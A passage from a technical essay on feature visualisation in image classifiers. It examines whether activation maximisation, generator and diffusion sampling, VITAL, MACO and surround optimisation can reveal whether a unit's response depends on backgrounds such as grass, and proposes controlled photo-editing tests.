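| It is linear and has one input, or it is constant | Yes | Yes |

In an invented example, an image is described by two numbers between 0 and 1, the strength of a dog's face, a, and the strength of grass, g. One unit computes a and ignores grass. Another computes the larger of a and 0.9g. For both units, a full face without grass gives the highest activation, 1, and an image with neither gives the lowest, 0, so optimisation could produce the same pictures for both. A photograph of grass without a dog, with g = 1, gives 0 for the first unit and 0.9 for the second. A single prediction based on those pictures would be wrong by at least 0.45 for one of the units.

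Even when an optimised image includes the background, the viewer learns only that the background raises the activation, not by how much. Suppose one unit computes 0.9a + 0.1g and another computes 0.1a + 0.9g. Both reach their maximum of 1 when the face and the grass are at full strength, so both optimised images show a dog on a lawn. But grass alone gives 0.1 for the first unit and 0.9 for the second.

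The result for linear units depends on how the image is constrained, though. Geirhos and colleagues allow every pixel to take any value between 0 and 1, so in the best image a pixel with a tiny positive weight is as bright as one with a large positive weight. Erhan and colleagues instead fix the image's norm, which makes the best image a scaled copy of the weights, so the two extreme images and their activations determine a linear unit completely. This doesn't solve the problem for units deep in a network, which are not linear, but it means the constraint affects how much even a perfect maximum can reveal.

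The theorems also describe what can be guaranteed in the worst case. The misleading second unit has to exist among all possible functions of its kind, but it need not occur in any trained network. People predicted the effect of a hidden patch somewhat better with optimised images than without references, so these images contain some information about real units. But the theorems rule out concluding from the extreme images alone that a unit ignores a blank area, because that conclusion requires other knowledge about the unit.

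### How a network processes optimised images

Geirhos and colleagues also looked for signs of the same problem in an unmodified GoogLeNet. They reasoned that if an optimised image for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, the network should process that image much as it processes photographs of cats.

They compared the activations that two images produced in each layer, using Spearman's rank correlation. This is high if the neurons that respond most to one image also tend to respond most to the other. For each layer, they made three comparisons:

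- photographs of the same category, such as two cats, which gives s_same
- photographs of different categories, such as a cat and an aeroplane, which gives s_diff
- photographs of a category and the optimised image for that category's output, which gives s_opt

They then put the results on a common scale, which amounts to

similarity = (s_opt − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

The similarity is 1 if the optimised image resembles photographs of its category as much as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them only as much as photographs of another category do. For example, if the correlations in some layer were 0.60 between photographs of the same category, 0.40 between photographs of different categories, and 0.42 between the optimised image and photographs of its category, the similarity would be 0.1.

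The similarity was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, the activations for a photograph of a cat differed about as much from those for an optimised "cat" image as from those for a photograph of a pizza. Similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimised image may have different edges and colours from a photograph, but they expected the two to produce similar activations in layers that respond to parts of objects. They conclude that optimised images don't explain how networks process photographs.

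I think that conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The comparison covers a whole layer, including many neurons that may have little influence on the "cat" output. An image could activate the few neurons that matter in the right way and still score badly because its colours, repeated fragments and artificial textures affect the others.

Missing backgrounds could partly explain the low similarity. Photographs of cats often share sofas, carpets and gardens, which contribute to s_same but may be absent from the optimised image. Geirhos and colleagues did not separate this from the other differences. Repeating the comparison with the backgrounds of the cat photographs replaced by grey would show how much of the gap the backgrounds account for. A large effect would mean only that backgrounds change activity in the earlier layers, and the "cat" output might still not depend on them.

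The same paper shows that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its optimised images mislead while its responses to photographs stay almost the same.

### Optimised images as hypotheses

People who use optimised images can reply that an optimised image suggests a hypothesis about a unit, which the researcher then checks against photographs, and that nobody should treat the image as proof. Researchers studying curve detectors worked this way. *Don't trust your eyes* quotes Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, who acknowledged in 2017 that optimised images can't provide a satisfactory understanding by themselves.

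Geirhos and colleagues largely accept this. They recommend using optimised images to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and they advise researchers to combine these images with dataset examples and other methods. They also warn that the combination can fail, because someone can manipulate a network's dataset examples too.

I find this a good defence of the method, but it requires someone to change the lawn in a photograph and measure the activation. Looking at both kinds of picture is not enough. In the occlusion experiment, people who saw five photographs and four optimised images did no better than people who saw nine of either kind.

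A blank area is also harder to turn into a hypothesis than a visible pattern. If an optimised image shows a snout, the researcher knows to cover or remove snouts in photographs. A grey area could stand for grass, snow, a sofa or nothing, so the researcher does not know what to test. Dataset examples are more useful at this stage because they show which backgrounds usually surround the pattern, and the researcher can test those.

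## Whether a background in the image comes from the unit or from the image prior

A method that draws a realistic scene around the pattern gives the researcher a specific background to test. But the scene may come from the method's image prior, which favours some images over others regardless of what the unit responds to.

*Feature Visualization* warned that, with strong regularisation, a background may come from the image prior rather than the unit. The methods below restore backgrounds in different ways, and the prior affects what we can learn about the unit from each one.

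### Searching through an image generator

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) introduced an influential early method that changes the input of a generator instead of changing pixels directly. A generator is a second network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image.

Their main generator reversed part of CaffeNet, an early convolutional classifier. CaffeNet converts a photograph into 4,096 activations in a late layer, and the generator learned to turn those activations back into the photograph. In training, its output had to resemble the original photograph and produce similar activations. It also had to fool another network that tried to tell generated images from real ones. The search keeps the generator's weights fixed and looks for the code

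y* = argmax [a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖]

where G(y) is the image drawn from code y, a is the unit's activation, and λ = 0.005 sets a small penalty on large codes. The search also keeps each number in the code within a range based on the codes of real photographs.

Nguyen and colleagues saw the scenes as informative. They argue that grass in an image synthesised for the lawn-mower unit is stronger evidence that the unit responds to grass than grass in a photograph of a mower on a lawn.

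This argument is weaker with a generator than with pixels, because the generator changes many pixels together. For one number y_j in the code, the gradient is

∂a/∂y_j = Σ_i (∂a/∂x_i)(∂x_i/∂y_j)

where x_i is the value of pixel i. Suppose that raising y_j draws both a mower and the grass under it. If the unit ignores grass, the grass pixels add nothing to the sum, but the mower pixels still make it positive. The search therefore raises y_j, and grass appears along with the mower. Even if another number in the code could remove the grass, the unit's activation would give the search no reason to change it.

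In their 2016 experiments, Nguyen and colleagues compared generators that reversed different layers of CaffeNet. Codes from convolutional layers typically produced repeated fragments, while codes from later layers, whose neurons receive information from the whole image, produced more coherent scenes. The network under study was the same each time, so the layout depended at least partly on the generator. The researchers also chose the search settings that gave the best-looking images, which probably favoured realistic surroundings.

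There is also evidence on the other side. In their later survey, Nguyen and colleagues report that the generator could draw blurry and cut-up images. When they trained CaffeNet on photographs with swapped colour channels, the optimised images had the swapped colours. In the captioning experiment described earlier, the generator drew branches without birds, so it does not always complete a familiar scene.

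However, the swapped colours affected the units' activations, so maximising those activations could push the image away from ordinary photographs. Grass would not have this effect for a unit that ignores it. According to the survey, it is unclear whether a visual feature in such an image comes from the prior, the network or both.

One of the survey's examples shows the difficulty. Highlighted regions of photographs suggested that a unit in a scene classifier detected television screens. The generator's images also showed people on the screens, and Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the unit detects the people too. That may be true, but screens in photographs often show people, so the generator could have added them. Erasing the people from a photograph of a screen would be a better test.

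Reviewers for NIPS (2016), which accepted the generator paper, raised related doubts in their published reviews. The paper reports no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its image is. One reviewer asked why more recognisable images should then improve anyone's understanding of the unit. Another asked what advantage the method had over choosing the photographs that activate the unit most.

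A third reviewer could not tell how far the method was just retrieving training photographs or small variations of them. Nguyen and colleagues had compared their images with the nearest training photographs of the same class and found no evidence of memorisation. That addresses the concern about copying, but a generator can still add a new lawn under a mower because mowers usually appear on lawns in its training photographs.

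A researcher can get better evidence from a generator by comparing two opposite searches than by making a single image that maximises the activation. In the fiddler-crab experiment by Augustin and colleagues, one search added sand and the opposite search removed it.

### Sampling images instead of finding one maximum

In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) treat the prior as an explicit part of the explanation. They ask how a unit's activation would reshape the distribution of natural images, and they sample from the reshaped distribution instead of looking for one best image.

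Let p(x) be the probability density of natural images and s(x) the unit's activation. The aim is to find a distribution q whose average activation is at least m and which otherwise stays as close to p as possible. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(q‖p) = ∫ q(x) log[q(x)/p(x)] dx

which is zero when the two distributions are the same. To minimise it at a fixed average activation, one adds a multiplier β for the activation and sets the derivative with respect to q to zero. This makes log[q(x)/p(x)] − βs(x) the same for every image, so

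q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. At β = 0, q is just the distribution of natural images. Raising β gives more weight to images that activate the unit strongly.

An invented example shows what this does to backgrounds. Suppose animals appear in 10 per cent of images. Grass appears in 80 per cent of the images with animals and in 20 per cent of the rest, so 26 per cent of all images contain grass. One unit adds 5 to its activation for an animal and ignores grass. A second unit adds 5 for an animal and 1 for grass. With β = 1, the formula gives these proportions:

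| Content | Natural images | Samples for the unit that ignores grass | Samples for the unit that responds to grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and grass | 8% | 75% | 89% |
| Animal, no grass | 2% | 19% | 8% |
| Grass, no animal | 18% | 1% | 1% |
| Neither | 72% | 5% | 2% |

For the unit that ignores grass, about 77 per cent of samples contain grass, almost three times the share among natural images. The formula has worked correctly, because it selects images of animals and animals usually stand on grass. Anyone who compared the samples with natural images in general would wrongly conclude that grass drives the unit.

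The effect of grass shows up only among images that contain animals. About 92 per cent of these samples contain grass for the second unit, compared with 80 per cent for the first, which is the same share as in nature. A picture of an animal on grass is therefore only 1.14 times as likely to come from the second unit as from the first. Even with four animal pictures, all four would contain grass 41 per cent of the time for the first unit and 70 per cent of the time for the second.

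In 100 animal samples from each unit, one would expect about 80 with grass for the first unit, give or take 4, and about 92 for the second. Someone could notice this difference only if they knew how often the prior itself puts animals on grass. Real images are also more complicated than this example. For instance, animals on grass might be larger or easier to see than other animals, which could raise the activation even if the grass had no effect.

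### What the most probable image leaves out

Zhou and colleagues use the same framework to criticise activation maximisation. Maximising s(x) − λR(x), where R is the regulariser, is equivalent to finding the single most probable image under

π(x) ∝ exp(s(x) − λR(x))

The regulariser stands in for an image prior, so the result depends on both what activates the unit and what the regulariser penalises. A second criticism is that the most probable image can be very unlike a typical sample.

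For example, under a prior that gives each pixel an independent, normally distributed deviation from grey, uniform grey is the most probable single image, but almost every sample is full of noise. For an image with 1,000 pixel values, a bound from the paper implies that fewer than one sample in 8,000 has a distance from uniform grey below 90 per cent of the typical value.

If a unit's activation does not depend on some area of the image, activation maximisation with a penalty on contrast leaves that area grey. Sampling from the prior that corresponds to this penalty would fill the area with noise, and sampling from natural images would fill it with scenery. The unit does not determine the area's content in any of these cases.

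Replacing the regulariser with a perfect model of photographs would not solve the problem if the search still looked for a maximum. In the invented example, an animal on grass is the most probable combination for both units. The search would produce an image with grass every time, even for the unit whose activation does not depend on it.

Zhou and colleagues also object to strict activation thresholds, such as choosing only the photographs that activate a unit most. For the unit that adds 1 for grass, a threshold just below 5 selects all images of animals, 80 per cent of which contain grass, while a threshold just above 5 selects only those with animals on grass. A tiny change in the threshold therefore makes grass look essential, although grass adds only 1 to the activation. With the exponential formula, the share of images containing grass changes gradually as β rises.

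### The diffusion sampler on DINOv3

Nobody has an exact formula for the distribution of natural images, so Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model trained on ImageNet as an approximation. Their sampler, EnergyDPS, works as follows:

1. It starts from random noise.
2. The diffusion model estimates the clean image behind the current noisy one.
3. The program runs this estimate through the network under study and computes how changing the noisy image would change the activation.
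4. It takes an ordinary denoising step, plus a step that raises the activation.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the noise is gone.

Zhou and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this process would sample from q. The ideal version needs a correction at each noise level that nobody can compute in general, so EnergyDPS uses the gradient from the estimated clean image instead. It also stops applying this gradient when the activation exceeds a set limit. The proportion of samples with grass could therefore differ from the formula's prediction even if the diffusion model were perfect.

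EnergyDPS was tested on a convolutional version of DINOv3, a successor to the general-purpose network DINOv2. The units were features from a transcoder, a variant of a sparse autoencoder. The test compared EnergyDPS with two other methods on 100 random features, at similar activations. The first, MACO, is a form of activation maximisation that keeps the strengths of the waves that make up an image close to those of photographs. The second, DiffExplainer, searches for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model produce images that activate the feature.

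Two automatic measures, QualiCLIP and NRQM, scored image quality. Four people also rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept. Higher scores are better on all three measures.

| Method | Average activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.423 | 4.49 | 2.02 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.326 | 6.75 | 1.79 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.579 | 6.78 | 2.88 |

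The human ratings here average four people's scores. The paper's main table gives 1.92, 1.95 and 2.92, which match the averages for the first three people only. EnergyDPS ranks the same either way, and two AI raters also preferred it. But the people differed greatly in how much they preferred it to MACO. One gave EnergyDPS 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave them 3.57 and 1.02.

These results show that EnergyDPS produces clearer images, but not whether the backgrounds affect the features' activations. Four pictures of dogs on lawns could get the highest rating even if the grass had no effect on the feature's activation.

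Zhou and colleagues replaced the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. The QualiCLIP quality score fell from 0.579 to 0.479, still above the other two methods, and the NRQM score hardly changed. A prior can therefore score fairly well even when it is badly suited to most features, so these scores are little help in deciding whether a background comes from the unit or the prior. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the images should be understood relative to the chosen prior.

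They also showed that something other than the feature can determine an image's content. They added a reward for matching a text description of a great white shark underwater. Across four images, the text-match score rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the content changed markedly, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. They cite this as a reason not to add text guidance when studying an internal feature. But their image prior enters the formula in the same way as the text reward, because p(x)exp(βs(x)) equals exp(log p(x) + βs(x)). The prior can therefore also change the scene without much change in the activation.

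Another example suggests that sampling images at several activation levels can reveal a background that activation maximisation would leave out. For one feature, weakly activating samples showed green surfaces and lines like a tennis court's, often without a clear ball. Strongly activating samples consistently showed a tennis ball, in more varied surroundings.

The court may drive the feature weakly, or it may be redundant and matter only when no ball is visible. The diffusion model may also have added the court because it goes with tennis. Removing the court from a picture without a ball would help distinguish these possibilities. Zhou and colleagues present the example as an illustration, and it concerns only one feature.

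For another feature, the paper compares 2,000 images generated without guidance with 2,000 guided images at each of several strengths. These sets were large enough to count how often particular surroundings appeared with and without the feature's influence, but the paper reports only overall measures of difference. Repeating such counts for many features would be slow, because EnergyDPS takes 96 seconds per image on an Nvidia H100 AI processor, or about 2.7 hours for 100 images of one feature.

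### Matching the activations of photographs

VITAL, the method by Görgün and colleagues, aims for realism differently. It adjusts an image until activations inside the network have a similar distribution to those produced by a set of reference photographs. It does this instead of maximising the unit's activation.

For each channel, VITAL sorts the activations from all positions in the image. It does the same for every reference photograph and averages the sorted lists. The search then reduces the squared difference between the image's list and the average list, so the largest activation in the image should match the average largest activation in the photographs, and so on down the list.

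Suppose a channel has four positions, and two reference photographs give sorted activations of 9, 1, 0, 0 and 7, 3, 0, 0. The target is 8, 2, 0, 0. If the image currently gives 6, 6, 5, 1, the mean squared difference is (4 + 16 + 25 + 1)/4 = 11.5. To reduce it, the search must strengthen one response and weaken the others. This discourages the repeated fragments that activation maximisation often produces. Sorting discards the positions, so a channel can match even if the pattern appears in a different place than in the photographs.

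Matching activations also reproduces backgrounds. If the reference photographs for a bird unit all show grass, the channels that respond to grass will be active in all of them. The search will then optimise the image to activate those channels too, even if they have no effect on the bird unit. Görgün and colleagues note that grass should be irrelevant to a bird's beak but may activate channels across many bird images and so mislead the viewer.

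For units inside the network, they therefore multiply each activation by a relevance score before matching. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that works backwards from the unit's activation, dividing it at each layer among the neurons that contributed. Suppose an ear channel and a grass channel both have an activation of 8, but their relevance to the unit is 0.9 and 0 (these numbers are invented). Matching activations alone gives both a target of 8. Matching the products gives targets of 7.2 and 0, so drawing grass does not improve the match.

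One example is an ear detector in a ResNet-50. In a photograph that activates the detector, one neuron in an earlier layer responds strongly to the ears and another to the background. The attribution method assigns relevance only to the neuron that responds to the ears. The image made for the ear detector without relevance scores includes irrelevant features, which largely disappear when the scores are used.

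The example shows that a background can be active without being relevant. But the evidence that the background is irrelevant comes from the attribution method itself. Görgün and colleagues do not report changing the photograph's background and measuring the ear detector's response. Likewise, grass may well be irrelevant to a particular beak unit, but this needs to be tested rather than assumed from the unit's name.

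### Measurements of VITAL

Görgün and colleagues made images for all the ImageNet classes and used CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text, to identify each image's class. The table gives the percentage CLIP identified correctly, with real photographs for comparison.

| Network under study | Photographs | VITAL | MACO | Wave-based method from *Feature Visualization* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
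| ResNet-50 | 69.1 | 66.6 | 12.9 | 6.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 65.7 | 63.5 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| DenseNet121 | 70.6 | 58.7 | 9.3 | 4.9 |
| ViT-L-16 | 64.8 | 68.2 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L-32 | 65.8 | 56.0 | 17.5 | 10.3 |

VITAL's images are much easier for CLIP to recognise, but the class images in this comparison came from the version without relevance scores. A lawn in one of them may therefore come only from the reference photographs, and it could have helped CLIP recognise the class.

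The tests on internal units did use relevance scores. Görgün and colleagues took 90 neurons in a ResNet-50 and compared the activations from generated images with those from the 50 photographs that activated each neuron most. Their main score, the area under the curve, is the chance that a random generated image activates the neuron more than a random photograph from this group. VITAL scored 0.56, so its images activated these neurons about as strongly as the photographs did. MACO scored 0.26 and the wave-based method 0.31, which is surprisingly low for images made to maximise an activation, and the settings may have suited those methods poorly.

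As part of the study, 58 people described class images in their own words. Their descriptions of VITAL's images were closer in meaning to the true class name than their descriptions of the other methods' images, with a median similarity score more than 0.2 higher.

A smaller study with 42 people used a multiple-choice task adapted from earlier work. For nine internal units, participants answered correctly 95 per cent of the time with VITAL, 89 per cent with MACO and 87 per cent with the wave-based method. The difference between VITAL and MACO is modest, and nine units is a small sample. Neither study measured the effect of backgrounds separately.

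### Dependence on the references and the relevance scores

One objection to VITAL is that its images depend on reference images chosen before the search begins. For a class output, the references are usually 50 random photographs of the class. For an internal unit, they are small patches of training photographs that activate it strongly. The search is unlikely to reveal a background that these patches cut off or rarely include.

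Görgün and colleagues used class images for a ResNet-50 to test part of this dependence. CLIP identified 57.6 per cent of the images made with 5 reference photographs, 66.6 per cent with 50 and 65.7 per cent with 100. When the photographs came from the test set instead of the training set, it identified 61.6 per cent. The method therefore does not need one particular set of photographs, but all these sets came from the same class and probably shared its usual surroundings.

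Adding photographs from outside the class to the references reduced CLIP's accuracy to 61.0 per cent with 5 such photographs, 56.2 with 10 and 47.3 with 20. The ResNet-50 still assigned at least 99.8 per cent of the images to the intended class. A network can thus recognise almost all the images even when unsuitable references have changed them noticeably, so recognition by the network under study is no evidence that the background comes from the unit.

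Relevance scores reduce the influence of the references but make the result depend on the attribution method. For the "agaric" class, a kind of mushroom, the image made without relevance scores showed the whole mushroom, while the one made with them concentrated on the cap and the colour of its spores. Görgün and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between an image that is easy to understand and one that is faithful to the network's reasoning. This assumes that the relevance scores are correct. If the stem also affects the class output, the image made with relevance scores leaves out part of what the network uses.

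The paper repeats some of its images with guided backpropagation, another attribution method, but compares the results only by eye. Agreement between the two methods would be reassuring, though both could make the same mistake. A stronger check would be to change an area with a high or low relevance score and see whether the unit's activation changes as predicted.

Relevance scores do not always remove the background. Görgün and colleagues also made images for feature directions found by CRAFT, a method for finding recurring concepts in a network's activations. The five leading concepts for the German shepherd class were grass and the dog's face, ear, leg and body. VITAL produced a separate image for the grass concept, although people assigned the labels by looking at the images.

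VITAL can also leave out a redundant background. The earlier unit outputs the larger of a face signal and a grass signal. If a reference photograph contains both and the face signal is larger, an attribution method that follows the larger signal gives the grass no relevance, so VITAL would not draw the grass.

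## How to test whether the background drives a given unit

A blank area in the generated image doesn't show what to change in a photograph, so a test of the background has to start from some other clue. Some visualisation methods provide one, although most can miss the same regions that activation maximisation leaves out.

### What MACO's transparency map records

MACO, which served as a comparison for EnergyDPS and VITAL, comes with a map of which parts of the optimised image matter. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, designed the method for large recent networks, where earlier methods tend to produce fine-grained noise. MACO treats an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. The search fixes the magnitudes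 at their averages over natural photographs and adjusts only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r e^(iφ))

Here r contains the magnitudes, φ contains the phases, and F⁻¹ adds the waves up into an image.

MACO fixes the magnitudes of the waves that make up an image. The sum of the squared pixel values depends only on these magnitudes, so every image that MACO can produce has the same total squared contrast. Each wave also extends across the whole image, so changing its phase to improve a dog's face alters pixels far from the face. Shapes can therefore appear in an area even if they don't increase the activation. Fel and colleagues use the transparency map to hide such unimportant elements.

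The map needs no extra optimisation, unlike the earlier method with semi-transparent images. The program already computes the gradient for every pixel to adjust the phases. It averages these gradients over the search and makes the areas with low averages transparent.

However, the paper describes the map as an average of gradients in the main text, but as the intensity of changes to the image in an appendix caption. A map of changes would show where the optimiser changed the image, so it could not reveal a region that the optimiser left out. A map of gradients could reveal some of these regions, because a pixel can have a steady gradient and still end up with little contrast.

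The earlier illustrative unit has 100 object pixels of weight 3 and 900 background pixels of weight 0.5. Its gradients equal the weights at every step, so such a map would have an average of 3 at each object pixel and 0.5 at each background pixel. Adding these up gives 300 for the object and 450 for the background, correctly showing that the background matters. But if the program turns the averages into opacity, the background is a sixth as opaque as the object and easy to overlook.

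Even the gradient version misses a background that has become redundant or whose suppressing detector has become inactive, because the gradient there is zero. The map also covers only the images that the search passed through, and perhaps none of them contained a lawn.

The experiment with 174 participants mentioned earlier also tested the map. The odds of a correct answer were about 2.0 times as high for people who saw MACO images with the map as for people who saw no optimised images, and about 2.5 times as high for people who saw MACO images without the map. The difference between the two MACO groups was not statistically significant, so the experiment provides no evidence that the map helped.

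But the final version of the task was a poor test of backgrounds. In a pilot with 42 people, Fel and colleagues placed one of the two squares where it left the activation highest. This was often on the background, and participants who saw no optimised images were right 83 per cent of the time. To make the task harder, the researchers moved that square to another object or another part of the same object. The pilot suggests that hiding a small piece of background usually affects a class output less than hiding part of the object, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a whole lawn.

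### Strengthening what is already in a photograph

A search can also start from a photograph that already has a background. Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Accentuation*, adjust a photograph to raise a unit's activation while keeping it close to the original. They maximise

a(τ(x)) − λ‖f(τ(x)) − f(τ(x₀))‖

where x₀ is the photograph, x is the altered image and a is the unit's activation. τ is a random crop with added noise, the same for both images, and f gives the activations in an early layer of the network. The number λ sets the price of departing from the photograph. If it is too low, the image changes everywhere, and if it is too high, nothing visible changes.

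Hamblin and colleagues measure the distance in an early layer because measuring it in pixels produced faint patterns across the whole image, especially in the background. Suppose two images of 100 pixels are each a uniform grey, one dark (0.4) and one light (0.6). The distance between them is √(100 × 0.2²) = 2. An image with equal stripes of both greys is only √(50 × 0.2²), or about 1.4, away from either. But a person would see the striped image as the most different of the three, and an early layer with edge detectors also responds to it very differently. Measuring the distance in that layer therefore penalises adding faint stripes to a plain wall more heavily.

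The penalty gives cleaner pictures but makes an unchanged background harder to interpret. Hamblin and colleagues write that "presumably unimportant regions of the image, such as the background" hardly change, but the penalty could also block changes that would have raised the activation slightly. They also point out that a photograph that already shows the feature as well as possible will not change at all. A lawn could therefore stay the same because it doesn't affect the unit or because it already contains everything the unit responds to.

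Running the search in reverse, to lower the unit's activation, would help distinguish these cases. If the lawn already activates the unit as much as it can, the reversed search should weaken or remove the lawn. Augustin and colleagues ran searches in both directions in DiG-IN.

Changes to the image can also mislead. When Hamblin and colleagues raised the "school bus" output for a photograph of an iguana, the search added bus-like features, although the network had detected none in the original. They therefore combine the altered image with an attribution map for the original photograph. They compare each attribution score with the scores from many photographs. Parts of the image that score below a lower cut-off become invisible, those above an upper cut-off become fully visible, and those in between become partly visible. With cut-offs of 2 and 10, for example, a score of 4 gives an opacity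 of (4 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.25. A lawn that scores 1 everywhere would disappear, even if its total contribution were large.

The altered images produce activations similar to those produced by photographs. Hamblin and colleagues made 1,751 of these images for 50 classes and compared activations across layers, as Geirhos and colleagues had done for ordinary optimised images. On average, the altered images' activations correlated better with those of photographs from the same class than the photographs' activations did with each other, even though the researchers excluded each image's starting photograph. This removes one objection to optimised images, but it doesn't show that the search changed every region that matters.

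The researchers also tested people on 50 units of GoogLeNet. Participants chose which of two photographs activated a unit. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time after seeing an altered photograph, 55.9 per cent after seeing a dataset example and 50.3 per cent with no explanation. The advantage over dataset examples is small, and the design favoured the altered photographs, because the researchers deliberately explained photographs that differed from the dataset examples. They did not score backgrounds separately.

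### Showing the most active patch

A simpler aid for vision transformers is to show where in a dataset example the feature responds. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports on about 6,600 sparse-autoencoder features from all layers of three transformers. The researchers displayed each feature's most active patch and class beside the photograph that activated it most, because this made the features easier to interpret. Features in early layers often looked meaningless in whole photographs but were clear at the level of a patch. One responded to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lay within a single patch.

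For a feature like this, the patch is probably a good guide to what matters. It is much less reliable in deeper layers, where information from the whole image has mixed. Like Han, Kim and Kwak's apparent mouth detector, a feature could peak in one place and depend on another. If it peaked on a dog's face but depended partly on the lawn, showing the face patch would draw the viewer's attention away from the lawn.

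The patch is still useful for choosing what to test. A researcher can keep it fixed and change the rest of the photograph in stages, first the dog's body and then the scene.

### Optimising only the surround

Many neurons in the visual cortex respond to a small central region of the visual field, and what appears around that region can strengthen or weaken the response. In *Pattern completion and disruption characterize contextual modulation in mouse visual cortex* (2023), Fu, Shrinivasan and colleagues kept a neuron's preferred central pattern fixed and searched for the surroundings that changed its response most.

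It is hard to compute gradients through a living brain, so Fu and colleagues first trained a convolutional network to predict the neurons' responses. They recorded from awake mice that saw natural images, some in full and some with everything outside a central disc masked. One such model used 7,741 neurons and 4,182 image presentations. The experiment then had four steps:

1. Activation maximisation on the model produced the preferred central pattern for a neuron.
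2. The program kept the pixels of that pattern fixed and filled the surround with random noise.
3. A second search changed only the surround for 1,000 steps. One version raised the predicted response and another lowered it.
4. The next day, the researchers showed the images to the same mice and recorded the same neurons.

With the surround that should strengthen the response, 28.4 per cent of 960 neurons responded significantly more than to the central pattern alone, and 2.6 per cent responded significantly less, which is about what the statistical test would produce by chance. With the surround that should weaken the response, 55.1 per cent of 510 neurons responded significantly less and 0.4 per cent responded significantly more.

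For more than a quarter of the neurons in the first test, the preferred central pattern left out surroundings that could raise the response further. Suppression was even more common, but a search that only raises the response cannot reveal it. Surroundings that strengthened the response appeared to continue the central pattern, while those that weakened the response disrupted it.

The effects also reached well beyond the receptive field found by standard measurements. The average receptive field measured with small spots was 23.4 degrees of visual angle across, the preferred central pattern was 31.3 degrees, and the image with a strengthening surround was 51.4 degrees.

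The procedure is easier with an artificial unit. The researcher can compute gradients through the network itself, without a second network as a stand-in, and the same image gives the same activation every time. Pan, DeForge and Schwartz (2023), in *Generalizing biological surround suppression based on center surround similarity*, applied the procedure to AlexNet and VGG16, two older convolutional networks. They found each neuron's centre by enlarging a disc of stripes until the response reached at least 95 per cent of its peak. They then optimised the image in the centre, held it fixed, and optimised the rest of the receptive field both to raise and to lower the response.

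Their result differs from the one in mice. The most suppressive surround usually resembled the centre, with similar colours or shapes, and the most strengthening surround looked different. The two groups defined the centre differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. The result suggests another reason why an image optimised for a single artificial neuron may show one pattern on a plain field. More copies of the pattern nearby might suppress the neuron.

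Pan and colleagues also found that the effect of a surround can depend on what is in the centre. When they swapped the colours of the centre, the most suppressive surround often changed colour too, mainly in the later layers of VGG16. They explain this with a unit that adds the outputs of two detectors, A and B. Each detector gives 1 for its own pattern in the centre, subtracts 0.8 if the same pattern appears in the surround, and replaces negative totals with zero. With pattern A in the centre, a surround of A lowers detector A's output to 0.2, while a surround of B changes nothing because detector B is already at zero. With B in the centre, only a surround of B has an effect. A test with a single central pattern can therefore miss a background that affects the unit when a different pattern is in the centre.

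For the unit with 1,000 weighted pixels, a separate search means the background no longer shares a contrast limit with the object. Suppose the object stays at a contrast of 1 and the 900 background pixels have their own limit of 900 on total squared contrast. The search gives each background pixel a contrast of 1, which adds 450 to the activation. When the object and background shared a limit, the background added only about 212.

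To cover all four readings of a blank area, a researcher needs at least three searches. The first raises the activation with the object in place. The second lowers it with the object still in place, which can reveal suppression. The third raises it with the object removed, which can reveal a redundant background. The searches should measure one neuron at the object's position, because with a channel objective the search could fill the surround with more copies of the object.

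The main weakness is that an optimised surround may not resemble any real background. Fu and colleagues found that their optimised surrounds changed responses more than natural ones did. In an artificial network, the search may also find fine noise that no photograph contains. Pan and colleagues add that artificial neurons have no clean boundary between centre and surround, and that some responded to the surround alone. A large effect from an optimised surround therefore shows that changing that area can affect the unit's response, but the researcher still has to test whether real lawns do.

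### Four versions of a photograph

A direct test of whether a lawn drives the unit needs four kinds of image: the dog on the lawn, the same dog on unrelated backgrounds, the lawn without the dog, and the unrelated backgrounds without the dog. The last kind is necessary because a kitchen or a street may itself affect the unit. The activations below are invented, and each row illustrates a different role the lawn could play.

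| Role of the lawn | Dog on its lawn | Dog on unrelated backgrounds | Lawn alone | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unit is indifferent to it | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| It drives the unit | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| It acts only when the dog is present | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| It is redundant when the dog is present | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| It suppresses the unit | 6 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

We can tell the rows apart by calculating the lawn's effect with the dog (the first column minus the second) and without the dog (the third minus the fourth). These effects are 4 and 3 in the second row. In the third they are 4 and 0, so a researcher who tested the lawn's effect only without the dog would wrongly conclude that the lawn doesn't matter.

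The third row does not necessarily mean that the lawn's effect depends on the dog. Suppose the dog supplies 10 and the lawn 4, and the unit subtracts 4 from their total and replaces negative results with zero. The activations are then 10 for both, 6 for the dog alone, 0 for the lawn alone and 0 for neither. Before the cut-off at zero, the last value is −4, so the lawn adds 4 with or without the dog. If the network applies such a cut-off, the researcher should also record the value before it.

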